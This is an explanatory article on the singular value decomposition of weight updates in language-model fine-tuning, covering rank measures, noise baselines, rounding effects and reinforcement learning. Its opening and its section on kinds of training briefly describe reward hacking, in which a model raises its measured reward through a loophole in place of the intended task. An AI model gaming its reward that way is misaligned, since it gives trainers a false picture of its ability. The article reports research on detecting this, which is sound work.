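# Dominant update directions in neural network training

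## What is a weight update, and what is its leading direction?

Most of the numbers a neural network learns, called weights, are stored in rectangular tables called weight matrices. Training changes these weights, and the change to one matrix, its weight update, is also a matrix. The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra, splits this update into directions ordered by strength. The strongest are called the dominant update directions, and the first of these is the leading direction. Researchers study them because in some kinds of training, chiefly the reinforcement learning of language models, a single direction per matrix seems to account for most of the model's improvement. Preliminary evidence also suggests that the leading direction turns further when a model learns to exploit its reward than when it learns the intended task.

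### Weights, steps and checkpoints

A weight matrix W turns a list of numbers h (a vector) into another list, y = Wh, in which each number is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. A language model has many such matrices. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured seven per layer: four in the attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and three in the MLP part, which processes each position separately. That makes 168 matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, and 252 in the larger Qwen3-8B. Such studies decompose each matrix's update separately and usually report an average over matrices or layers.

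At each training step, the model processes a batch of examples and a loss function scores the result, where lower is better. The gradient gives, for each weight, how quickly the loss changes as that weight increases. An optimizer then moves each weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss. In plain gradient descent, that distance is the slope times a small constant called the learning rate. AdamW and similar optimizers, the usual choice for language models, also average over past gradients and rescale the move for each weight. The training program periodically saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint.

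The single-step update is the change that one optimizer step makes, W_t − W_{t−1}. The cumulative update is the whole change since the start,

ΔW_t = W_t − W_0,

which is the sum of all the single-step updates so far. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define their object of study this way, and "update" on its own means the cumulative update. The sum can be much tidier than its parts. A weight that moves by +3, −2, +3 and −2 has traveled 10 units and ended 2 units from where it began. Two cumulative updates from the same run also overlap: ΔW_80 contains every step that went into ΔW_20, so some resemblance between them comes for free.

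W_0 is the model at the start of the training stage under study, which is rarely the original random network. It has to be the right model, and Altaf checked this with the cosine, a measure of how far two lists of numbers point the same way (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular). For the open model OLMo 2 1B, the released fine-tuned checkpoint had a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model, but 0.995 with a different published checkpoint, which was evidently close to the true base. Subtracting the wrong base still gave a matrix whose concentration resembled that of a normal fine-tuning update, so Altaf could not have detected the error from the concentration alone.

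### Kinds of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the network starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Later training is some type of fine-tuning, and the type greatly affects what the update looks like.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pretrained model to reproduce given answers. Altaf used 10,000 instructions with reference answers, computed the loss only on the answer tokens, and made three passes through the data. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, used roughly 100,000 worked solutions to math problems. In both cases, training raises the probability of text that comes from outside the model.

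In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model has no text to copy. It writes its own answers, and a program checks the final result, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to one prompt; Cai and colleagues sampled eight. If three of the eight are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other five earn 0, the group average is 0.375. A right answer then scores 0.625 above the average and a wrong one 0.375 below. Standard GRPO divides these differences by their spread, then makes the tokens of the better answers more probable and those of the worse answers less so. If all eight are right, or all wrong, the differences are zero and the prompt gives no signal about which answer to prefer. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*,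 mention two ways to restrain these changes. A clipping rule limits how much one round of answers can shift the probabilities, and a penalty grows as the model departs from a reference copy.

Comparisons between SFT and RLVR rarely hold everything else fixed. Cai and colleagues ran SFT at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and reinforcement learning at 10⁻⁶, with different batch sizes (1,024 and 512) and different math datasets. The resulting updates may differ because of any of these choices, as well as the training objective.

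Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update. If the thin matrices share an inner dimension r, the update can have at most r directions, whatever the data. A concentrated LoRA update is therefore partly a result of the design, whereas Cai and colleagues stress that theirs arose with all parameters trainable. How small r can be without hurting performance is unsettled for RLVR. An earlier report found that r = 16 matched full fine-tuning, but LoRA with a high r broke down in the runs reported in *Structure Over Scale* (2026). *Structure Over Scale* attributes the disagreement to the combined effect of batch size, learning-rate schedule and other settings, with no universal threshold for r.

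A reward is only a stand-in for what the trainer wants. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. In Deng and colleagues' experiments on math problems, the shortcut was a loophole in the text that the model reads. A clean run is a training run in which the model does not learn such a shortcut. Runs that use different training methods, such as SFT and RLVR, can both be clean and still produce quite different updates.

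### An update worked in numbers

In this example, training has changed the matrix of a layer with two inputs and two outputs by an update ΔW, whose first row is (3, 0) and second row is (4, 5). The entries of a real update are tiny fractions, but only the proportions matter here. The matrix comes from the textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)*, which works out its decomposition in full.

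For an input h, the update adds ΔWh to the layer's output. The inputs of length 1 form a circle, and the corresponding changes ΔWh form an ellipse. *Singular Value Decomposition* (Agron, 2026) introduces the subject with this picture. The long half-axis of the ellipse is the largest change that any input of length 1 can produce, and its length is the largest singular value, σ₁. The unit vector along that axis is the left singular vector u₁, and the input that produces this change is the right singular vector v₁. The short axis gives σ₂, u₂ and v₂ in the same way.

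| Direction | Singular value | Right vector (input side) | Left vector (output side) | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | √45 ≈ 6.71 | v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 | u₁ = (1, 3)/√10 | 45/50 = 90% |
| Weaker | √5 ≈ 2.24 | v₂ = (−1, 1)/√2 | u₂ = (−3, 1)/√10 | 5/50 = 10% |

The vectors v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, and so are their images. Agron points out that this is unusual, since matrices skew most right angles. This matrix sends the perpendicular inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (3, 4) and (0, 5), which meet at about 37 degrees. For a larger matrix, square or not, we repeat the procedure by finding the input that the matrix stretches most, then the most stretched input perpendicular to it, and so on.

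The energy of an update is the sum of its squared singular values, here 45 + 5 = 50. Squaring and adding the entries gives the same total (9 + 0 + 16 + 25). The leading direction, the pair u₁ and v₁, holds 90% of the energy. A 90% share means less in a two-by-two matrix, where the leading share is always at least 50%, than in a matrix with 1,000 directions, where it can be as low as 0.1%. Any share therefore needs to be compared with a noise baseline, the value of the same measure on a random matrix of the same shape. Stable rank, the total energy divided by the energy of the leading direction, is the reciprocal of the leading share, here 50/45, or about 1.1.

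Multiplying a singular value by the outer product of its two vectors (a column times a row) gives a matrix. For the leading direction, this matrix is the rank-1 component σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). For the weaker direction, the matrix has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The two matrices add up to ΔW.

What the rank-1 component does to an input fits in one line:

σ₁u₁v₁ᵀh = σ₁⟨v₁, h⟩u₁.

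The dot product ⟨v₁, h⟩ measures how much of the pattern v₁ the input contains, and the output moves along u₁ by that amount times σ₁. In the example, the component adds 1.5(a + b) times (1, 3) to the output for an input (a, b), so only the sum a + b matters and the output can move along only one line. For the input (1, 1), the component adds (3, 9), the same as the full update. For (1, 0), it adds (1.5, 4.5), while the full update adds (3, 4). For (1, −1), it adds nothing, while the full update adds (3, −1). Cai and colleagues call the component a key-value operator, in which v₁ is the key that selects an input feature and u₁ is the value, the change written into the output. Deng and colleagues interpret the vectors the same way.

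The input (1, −1) also shows why energy is an imperfect measure of a direction's importance. Energy weights all input directions equally, but the inputs to a real layer are far from evenly spread. If most inputs resembled (1, −1), the direction with 10% of the energy would cause nearly all of the change in the layer's output.

### Two decompositions with one name

The term "rank-1" covers two different calculations in this literature. One is the matrix SVD just described, which takes the update to one matrix at one checkpoint and finds its input and output directions. Cai and colleagues compute it afresh at every checkpoint. (Their label "Rank-1%" is a further trap, since it refers to the top 1 percent of directions, about 40 in a matrix that has 4,000.)

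Wei and colleagues use the trajectory SVD. They write all the entries of ΔW_t for one matrix as a single long row, do the same for every checkpoint, and stack the rows into a table. A matrix with m rows and n columns, saved at T checkpoints, gives a table of T rows and mn columns. The SVD of this table finds directions too, but its leading right singular vector has one entry for every weight in the matrix. Folded back into the shape of the matrix, it is a pattern of change P. Each checkpoint gets one coefficient c_t, the amount of the pattern present at step t, and the approximation reads

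W_t ≈ W_0 + c_t P.

P can be a full-rank matrix, with as many input and output directions as its shape allows, because this calculation doesn't restrict its rank. If P is 1,000 by 1,000, it takes a million numbers to write down, while a rank-1 matrix of the same size takes about 2,000. Low rank in the matrix sense means that an update affects inputs in a simple way at one moment, whereas in the trajectory sense it means that the weights move along few directions over time.

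A trajectory can have a single direction even when the update matrix at each checkpoint is not close to rank 1. Suppose the update at checkpoint 1 has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the update is twice that matrix at checkpoint 2 and three times it at checkpoint 3. The flattened updates are (1, 0, 0, 1), (2, 0, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 0, 3). These are multiples of one another, so the path is straight and the trajectory SVD finds a single direction with 100% of the energy. But each update matrix has two equal singular values, so even the best rank-1 approximation would lose half of the update's energy.

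The leading share can also be higher for the matrix SVD than for the trajectory. Suppose the update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) at checkpoint 1, and rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) at checkpoint 2. Each matrix has rank 1, so the matrix SVD gives a leading share of 100% both times. But the right singular vector turns by 45 degrees between the checkpoints, so the flattened updates (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) are not multiples of each other, and the leading trajectory direction holds only 87% of the energy.

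When Wei and colleagues distinguish their method from that of Cai and colleagues, they note that a basis recomputed at each checkpoint may rotate during training. The trajectory SVD uses one fixed basis for the whole observation window, so a rotation appears as energy outside the leading direction. A result about one decomposition can't be assumed to hold for the other without further evidence.

### Comparing directions across checkpoints

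Direction similarity measures how far a leading direction has turned. For a single direction, it is the absolute cosine of the angle between the leading singular vectors at two checkpoints. A value of 1 means the direction has not turned, 0.8 means it has turned by about 37 degrees, and 0.1 means about 84 degrees. Unrelated vectors with many entries score close to zero. The average for random vectors with 1,000 entries is about 0.025.

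The similarity depends on which vectors are compared. Deng and colleagues compare left vectors, the output side, at checkpoints 20 and 80. In the two-checkpoint path above, the right vector turned by 45 degrees but the left vector is (1, 0) both times, so the input-side similarity is 0.71 and the output-side similarity is 1.

To compare several directions at once, Deng and colleagues use the mean canonical correlation. One picks a unit vector from each of the two subspaces so that the pair aligns as closely as possible, and records the cosine of the angle between them. One then repeats the search among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and averages the cosines. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give an equivalent method for what they call principal angles. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of the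 product of the transpose of one set of vectors with the other set.

The cosine has to be absolute because singular vectors have no fixed sign. Replacing u₁ by −u₁ and v₁ by −v₁ leaves σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ unchanged (flipping only one of them would reverse the component). Software picks the sign arbitrarily, so without the absolute value, an unchanged direction can have a cosine of −1. *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* (2022) reports that two standard Python libraries, numpy and scipy, tend to return eigenvectors of the same matrix that differ in sign or basis. *A Consistently Oriented Basis for Eigenanalysis* (2019) reports that when such vectors are tracked through time, coefficients switch sign even though the system has hardly changed. Tracing the path of u₁ across successive checkpoints, as Cai and colleagues do, therefore requires giving the vectors a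 common orientation first.

When the top two singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the update can greatly alter its leading direction, and taking an absolute value does not fix this. For example, an update with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has leading vectors that are both (1, 0). If training changes the rows to (1, 0) and (0, 1.01), no entry changes by more than 0.01 and the singular values are still 1.01 and 1. But the two directions swap ranks, so the leading vectors become (0, 1) and direction similarity drops from 1 to 0. The directions can also mix. With rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1), the leading vector is (1, 1)/√2, halfway between them. When the singular values are exactly equal, the ellipse becomes a circle, and in Agron's account no direction of greatest stretch exists. Any vector the software returns is an arbitrary choice.

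Singular values themselves do not behave like this. As the textbook chapter notes, they never move by more than the size of the change to the matrix. For the vectors everything depends on the gap. Yu and colleagues prove a bound that, for the leading direction, becomes

sin θ ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ε)ε / (σ₁² − σ₂²),

where θ is the angle between the old and the new leading vector and ε is the most that the change to the matrix can stretch an input of length 1. For the worked example, with singular values 6.71 and 2.24, a change of ε = 0.1 gives a sine of at most 0.07, a turn of less than 4 degrees. For singular values 1.01 and 1, a change of ε = 0.01, smaller in proportion, gives a bound of about 2. A sine never exceeds 1, so the bound rules out nothing. The textbook *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) draws the same lesson from the classical theorem behind this result: its bounds grow in proportion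 to the disturbance and shrink as the gap widens.

A low direction similarity can therefore mean that training is moving in a new direction, or only that two directions of almost equal strength have swapped order. The gap between σ₁ and σ₂ helps distinguish these cases, and Wei and colleagues suggest monitoring such gaps during training. Comparing subspaces also helps. If a third direction in the swap example had a singular value of only 0.1, the plane spanned by the two strong directions would not change, so the similarity would be 1 for two directions even though it was 0 for one. The cutoff must be chosen carefully, because a subspace that ends between two nearly equal singular values is unstable in the same way.

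## How concentrated is an update in its leading directions?

Some researchers call fine-tuning updates nearly full rank, while others call them low rank or even rank-1. Both descriptions can be true of the same matrix, because a typical update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Counting the directions gives a nearly full rank, but weighting them by energy shows that the update is concentrated in a few. Both kinds of measure need a noise baseline.

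### Five measures of rank

The strict rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. In a real update, almost no singular value is exactly zero, so the strict rank is close to the maximum and is a poor measure of concentration. Altaf compares five less strict measures. Below, p_i is the share of the energy in direction i.

- The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest.
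- The entropy effective rank first divides each singular value by the sum of all of them, giving shares q_i, and then takes exp(−Σ q_i log q_i). It equals k when k directions are equally strong and the rest are zero.
- The 90% energy rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy.
- The participation ratio is 1/Σ p_i².
- Stable rank, defined earlier, is 1/p₁ in this notation.

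A hypothetical 100 by 100 update has one singular value of 10, nine of 4, forty of 2 and fifty of 0.5. Its total energy is 100 + 144 + 160 + 12.5 = 416.5. The leading direction holds 24% of that, so the stable rank is 416.5/100, or about 4.2. The 90% energy rank is 43, because reaching the required 375 takes the ten strongest directions, which contribute 244, and 33 of the next forty. The third column gives approximate values for a random matrix of the same shape, calculated from the standard theory of large random matrices.

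| Measure | Invented update | Random matrix | Gap below random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 100 | 99 | none |
| Entropy effective rank | 72 | 80 | 10% |
| 90% energy rank | 43 | 51 | 16% |
| Participation ratio | 13 | 50 | 73% |
| Stable rank | 4.2 | 25 | 83% |

This invented update is as spread out as the random matrix by the threshold count, but six times more concentrated by stable rank. The threshold count also depends heavily on its cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 1% to 10% of the largest singular value gives a count of 50 for the update and about 87 for the random matrix.

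Three of these measures are closely related. The formula

R_α = (Σ p_i^α)^{1/(1−α)}

gives the number of nonzero directions when α = 0, the participation ratio when α = 2, and the stable rank as α grows without limit. A larger α gives more weight to the strongest directions. For any matrix at all, R_α can only fall or stay level as α rises, as Altaf points out. A stable rank far below the threshold count is therefore no discovery about training. What matters is how far each measure falls below its own value for noise.

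### The noise baseline

For stable rank, the baseline has a simple formula. If a matrix has m rows and n columns of independent random entries with variance 1, its total energy is close to mn. Random matrix theory puts its largest singular value close to √m + √n. The stable rank is therefore about

mn / (√m + √n)².

For a square matrix this is a quarter of the maximum, and for a long, thin one more. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the formula gives 25% of the maximum for the 896 by 896 attention matrices and 49% for the 4,864 by 896 MLP matrices. Altaf checked these figures by subtracting one random initialization of the model from another, which leaves pure noise. The results agreed with the formula to within about one percentage point for every shape.

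In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, training all its weights to predict the next token on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. In one 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrix, it took about half of all directions to capture 90% of the update's energy. Across the model, the number of directions needed was 10 to 100 times the rank that LoRA users typically choose, even at the first checkpoint, and it rose with further training.

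A large random square matrix also needs about half of its directions (51%) to hold 90% of its energy, so by this measure alone, the attention update is hard to tell from noise. Biderman and colleagues added weak random noise to a pretrained matrix and found that the resulting spectrum (the full list of singular values) resembled that of the fine-tuned matrix. In both matrices, the pretrained weights are much larger than what was added, so this comparison is a poor test of the update's own structure. Biderman and colleagues also warned that a low-rank solution might exist even if ordinary training does not find it, and that fine-tuning on instructions might give a less spread-out update.

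### Altaf's matched runs

Altaf fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of data: instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with the words in each scrambled. Altaf froze the embeddings (the table that turns each token into a vector), trained all the other weights and kept them in 32-bit precision. Each model's four runs used the same optimizer settings and the same number of training tokens, roughly 1.75 million per pass for Qwen and 1.9 million for SmolLM2. The table gives the results for Qwen fine-tuned on instructions, as a percentage of the maximum rank and averaged over 168 matrices.

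| Measure | SFT update | Noise | Gap below noise | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 97.3% | 99.6% | 2% | 97.6% |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6% | 92.8% | 12% | 84.6% |
| 90% energy rank | 54.1% | 71.6% | 24% | 59.0% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 75.4% | 49% | 53.7% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% | 78% | 17.8% |

The pattern matches the invented example. The threshold count is almost the same as for noise, but the stable rank is 4.5 times lower. The leading direction holds 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% for noise. This one direction does not explain the whole gap. After it is removed, the stable rank is still only 12.6% of the maximum, compared with 44.0% for noise after the same removal.

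The updates are concentrated only in a relative sense, since almost 96% of the energy lies outside the leading direction. The averages also cover matrices that differ widely. Stable rank was 3% of the maximum for the attention matrices that form queries and 25% for those that form values. SmolLM2's updates were more concentrated, with 8.3% of the energy in the leading direction and a stable rank one-fourteenth that of noise.

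The pretrained weights are a stricter comparison than noise because training has already given them structure. On average, the updates are also more concentrated than these weights, and on Qwen their stable rank is about half that of the weights. The exception on Qwen is the MLP's output matrix, where the SFT update and the weights have about the same stable rank.

### What concentration says about the training data

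Concentration does not appear to be a mark of learning to follow instructions, because the SFT update does not stand out from the others. On Qwen the stable ranks were 9.7% of the maximum for instructions, 9.3% for Wikipedia and 9.4% for code. On SmolLM2 they were 2.5%, 2.0% and 3.4%. The SmolLM2 differences are real, since repeating a run with a new seed and data sample moved the value by at most 0.03 percentage points, but instructions fell between the two ordinary kinds of text. The code runs took fewer optimizer steps because code files are long, but giving them as many steps as SFT widened the gap between code and SFT.

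Altaf also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training in which the model sees pairs of answers, one labeled as better, and learns to make the better one relatively more probable. Altaf trained the Qwen SFT model on 10,000 such pairs, then repeated the run as a control with the labels swapped in a random half of the pairs, which leaves no overall preference to learn. On about 190 new pairs, the first model favored the better answer 65% of the time (74% with a second seed) and the control 51%, about chance. The stable ranks of the two updates were nearly identical, at 5.3% and 5.5% of the maximum. Their directions differ somewhat, as discussed in the later comparison of different kinds of training.

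Scrambled text gave the most concentrated updates. The leading direction held 9% of the energy on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2, although a model can learn little from text in random order beyond how often each word occurs. This result remains unexplained. Altaf suspected that the update mainly pushed the model toward frequent tokens, but the leading directions of the instruction and code updates also lined up with token frequency in the later layers, so this could not explain why scrambled text gave more concentrated updates than they did.

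A large share in the leading direction is therefore no evidence that a model has learned something coherent. These controls are small, with one swapped run on one model and one scrambled run on each of two models, all at half a billion parameters or fewer and none using reinforcement learning. They still show that an update can be concentrated without reflecting a meaningful lesson.

All five measures use only an update's singular values, so they can be identical for two updates with very different effects. Altaf built an update with the same singular values as Qwen3-0.6B's real post-training update but with random directions. Adding it to the base model cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 59.5% to 5.8%. Adding the real update instead produces the released chat model, which scored 64.5% in its own prompt format.

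Measuring the whole weight matrix, rather than the update, can also miss damaging changes. Wu and colleagues found that post-training barely changes the entropy effective rank of the weights and took this as a sign that post-training is superficial. Altaf reproduced the finding on Qwen3-0.6B, where the rank changed by 0.13%. But a random update of the same size changed the rank by only 0.5%, even though the update ruined the model's math. The measure was also little help in choosing which directions to weaken. Applied to the update itself, it kept 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy, and shrinking the remainder to a fifth of its size left GSM8K accuracy unchanged.

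### Thirteen released updates

Altaf also measured thirteen updates between published checkpoints, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Seven lead from a base model to its instruction-following version, three are successive stages of OLMo 2 1B, and three lead to models specialized in code or math. Stable rank and its noise value are percentages of the maximum. The last column gives the share of weights whose stored value is identical in both checkpoints.

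| Update | Threshold count | Stable rank | Noise | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M instruct | 97.1% | 8.6% | 35.4% | 2.5% |
| SmolLM2-360M instruct | 96.4% | 3.9% | 35.6% | 2.7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B instruct | 95.9% | 7.5% | 33.6% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct | 99.0% | 28.0% | 43.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 96.9% | 5.1% | 43.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 98.9% | 12.4% | 34.2% | 1.5% |
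| Qwen3-8B | 98.0% | 8.2% | 37.3% | 2.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to SFT | 93.9% | 8.0% | 33.6% | 0.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 90.8% | 1.2% | 33.6% | 38.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to RL | 92.2% | 1.3% | 33.6% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 98.1% | 19.4% | 43.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 20.0% | 43.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 98.7% | 19.1% | 43.2% | 0.1% |

Every update has a threshold count above 90% and a stable rank 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. The released models differ in data, recipe and length of training, so the table cannot show which of these determines the concentration. For Qwen2.5, the update of the 0.5B instruction-following model is less concentrated than that of the code specialist of the same size, while the update of the 1.5B instruction-following model is more concentrated than that of either specialist.

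The two lowest stable ranks, from the DPO and reinforcement learning stages of OLMo 2, are also the least reliable. Both updates are less than half a percent of the size of the weights, and many of their entries are exactly zero. Altaf simulated the error from storing the weights at low precision. Only 13% of the directions in the DPO update, and 3% in the reinforcement learning update, were stronger than anything this error could produce alone.

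### Sparse updates and the rounding problem

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning gives nearly full-rank updates comes from Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They compared public checkpoints from before and after training with seven algorithms, counting DPO and similar preference methods as reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights appeared unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the figure was 86% after more than 8,000 steps. In the four models whose rank they report, the average rank of the update matrices was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum.

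An update can be both sparse and full rank. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has only 0.1% of its entries filled, yet all 1,000 of its directions are equally strong. A matrix of all ones has no zero entries but only one direction. The 99% figures come from a counting measure, and Altaf notes that Mukherjee and colleagues do not state the cutoff they used. Given the evidence above, such a count would be close to the maximum whether or not a few directions dominated.

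The sparsity is harder to interpret, because much of it comes from how computers store the weights. The checkpoints use bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits. The gaps between neighboring bf16 numbers grow with the size of the numbers, so rounding erases changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, common in reinforcement learning, a typical optimizer step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so changing the stored value would take about 26 steps in the same direction.

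*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured this effect in GRPO training of five models. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same. Standard training software keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, where small steps can add up, and converts it to bf16 for each pass through the model. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two copies on a 30-billion-parameter model. Under five reinforcement learning setups, more than 99.4% of the 32-bit weights changed in an average step, compared with 0.6% to 0.7% of the bf16 weights. In the GRPO run, 2.4% of the weights changed in a 16-bit format with finer spacing than bf16, and 0.07% changed in an 8-bit format.

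The problem seen in single steps persists over a whole run. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in 32-bit precision and got models with identical performance but no sparsity in the updates. They also found full-rank updates with every algorithm they tried. This is strong evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning leaves most of the network unchanged.

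The comparison rule also distorts the measured share of unchanged weights. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, whatever their size. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the unchanged share fell from 81% to 52% in one model trained with the PPO algorithm, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% in a GRPO model. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a tolerance that scales with the weight, which in effect tests whether the stored bf16 values are identical. They still found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RLVR, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT.

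Zhu and colleagues agree that the sparsity is superficial, and it largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But they argue that rounding cannot be the only cause. Since the training software accumulates changes in 32 bits, a weight that looks unchanged at the end must have moved very little over the whole run. Separate runs from the same model also tend to leave the same weights unchanged. The two accounts are compatible, because training determines how far each weight moves and the storage format determines whether that movement is visible. The RLVR and SFT checkpoints therefore differ in how much the weights changed, at least partly because reinforcement learning usually uses lower learning rates.

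As further evidence, Mukherjee and colleagues retrained models with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. The retrained models matched or exceeded the original test scores, and over 90% of their final weights agreed with those of the first run. Much of this agreement is expected from rounding, because if a weight's bf16 value never changes during a run, the model computes the same output whether or not that weight is frozen.

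Rounding can also change the rank of an update. Suppose training adds the same tiny amount to all four weights of a two-by-two matrix. The update is proportional to a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which has a single direction. If the top-right and bottom-left weights are large enough for rounding to erase their changes, the stored update is proportional to a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). This matrix has two equally strong directions, so the leading share drops from 100% to 50%. In a large matrix whose leading directions are well above the rounding error, rounding mainly adds many weak directions, which raise a threshold count but barely affect stable rank.

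Altaf also ran into this problem in a first round of experiments that stored the weights in bf16 during training. Between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed, and Altaf discarded the runs. The later runs in 32-bit precision still had threshold counts of 94% to 98% on Qwen, so an update can be nearly full rank by that measure without rounding. However, those runs covered SFT, ordinary text and DPO. The only reinforcement learning update Altaf compared with noise was the OLMo 2 stage, where rounding obscures most of the directions.

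### The spectrum after reinforcement learning

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct description of an RLVR spectrum. In almost all the linear layers examined, the largest singular value was far above the rest. The next few values dropped quickly, and the remainder declined slowly and almost in a straight line. The tail still held nearly all the energy because it contained so many directions. Altaf found the same broad shape after other kinds of fine-tuning.

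The steady decline alone does not support Ye and colleagues' inference that the tail is a systematic product of training rather than random noise. The sorted singular values of a random square matrix also decline almost in a straight line over most of their range, and Ye and colleagues show no noise baseline for their spectra. If the checkpoints were in bf16, rounding error could also contribute to the tail. Removing the tail and testing what the model can still do gives better evidence that it matters. Researchers also use this method to test whether the leading direction carries the learned skill.

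The spectrum has a practical consequence for such tests. The rank-1 component is so small compared with the full update that, according to Ye and colleagues, adding it to the base model unchanged would have too little effect. They therefore enlarge it until its energy equals that of the whole update, multiplying it by

‖ΔW‖ / σ₁ = 1/√p₁,

where ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the total energy. This factor is the square root of the stable rank. When the leading direction holds 4% of the energy, the factor is 5, so the "rank-1 model" moves five times as far along that direction as training did.

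## Does the leading direction carry what the model learned?

A direction's energy measures how far training moved the weights along it, not whether that movement helped the model. To find out whether it helped, researchers keep only the leading directions of a trained model's update, or remove them, and test what the model can still do. After reinforcement learning on math, a language model that keeps only the leading direction of each matrix's update scores almost as well as the fully trained model, though researchers enlarge that direction about fivefold to get this result. The same edit ruins a model trained with SFT.

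### Small subspaces and useful ones

The idea that fine-tuning needs few directions is older than these experiments. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, let a pretrained model move only within a small random subspace. They wrote the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ holds the pretrained weights, P is a fixed random matrix and z is a short list of numbers, the only ones the optimizer trains. With 200 numbers in z, the language model RoBERTa reached 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smallest number that reaches such a target is called the intrinsic dimension of the task. It tended to be lower for larger models.

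This experiment shows that a good solution exists in a small subspace, but ordinary training may not end up there. LoRA differs because it restricts the rank of each matrix's update, while a random 200-dimensional subspace can contain full-rank updates.

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, studied ordinary training instead. They examined the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction of its eigenvector. For a network that sorts images into k classes, about k eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. Soon after training began, nearly all of the gradient lay in the subspace spanned by the corresponding k eigenvectors, now usually called the dominant subspace. This subspace changed little afterward, although individual eigenvectors within it sometimes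 rotated quickly.

A small step along the gradient g lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², where η is the learning rate, so if almost all of g lies in the dominant subspace, a step restricted to that subspace should work almost as well. Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning may happen in a tiny subspace. One of their controls gave reason for caution, because a related measure of alignment was still 0.86 out of 1 when the labels were random and the network had no real pattern to learn.

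In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the inference directly. They trained small image and text classifiers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch. Once the dominant subspace held more than 95% of the gradient's length, they began removing part of every step. When they kept only the part inside the dominant subspace, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. The loss fell as fast as in ordinary training when they instead kept only the small part outside that subspace, called the bulk. The networks were still far from fully trained when the editing began, with training accuracy of about 53% for one image classifier and 69% for a small transformer.

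Their explanation is that the loss resembles a steep valley with a gently sloping floor. They illustrate it with two weights and the loss

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²).

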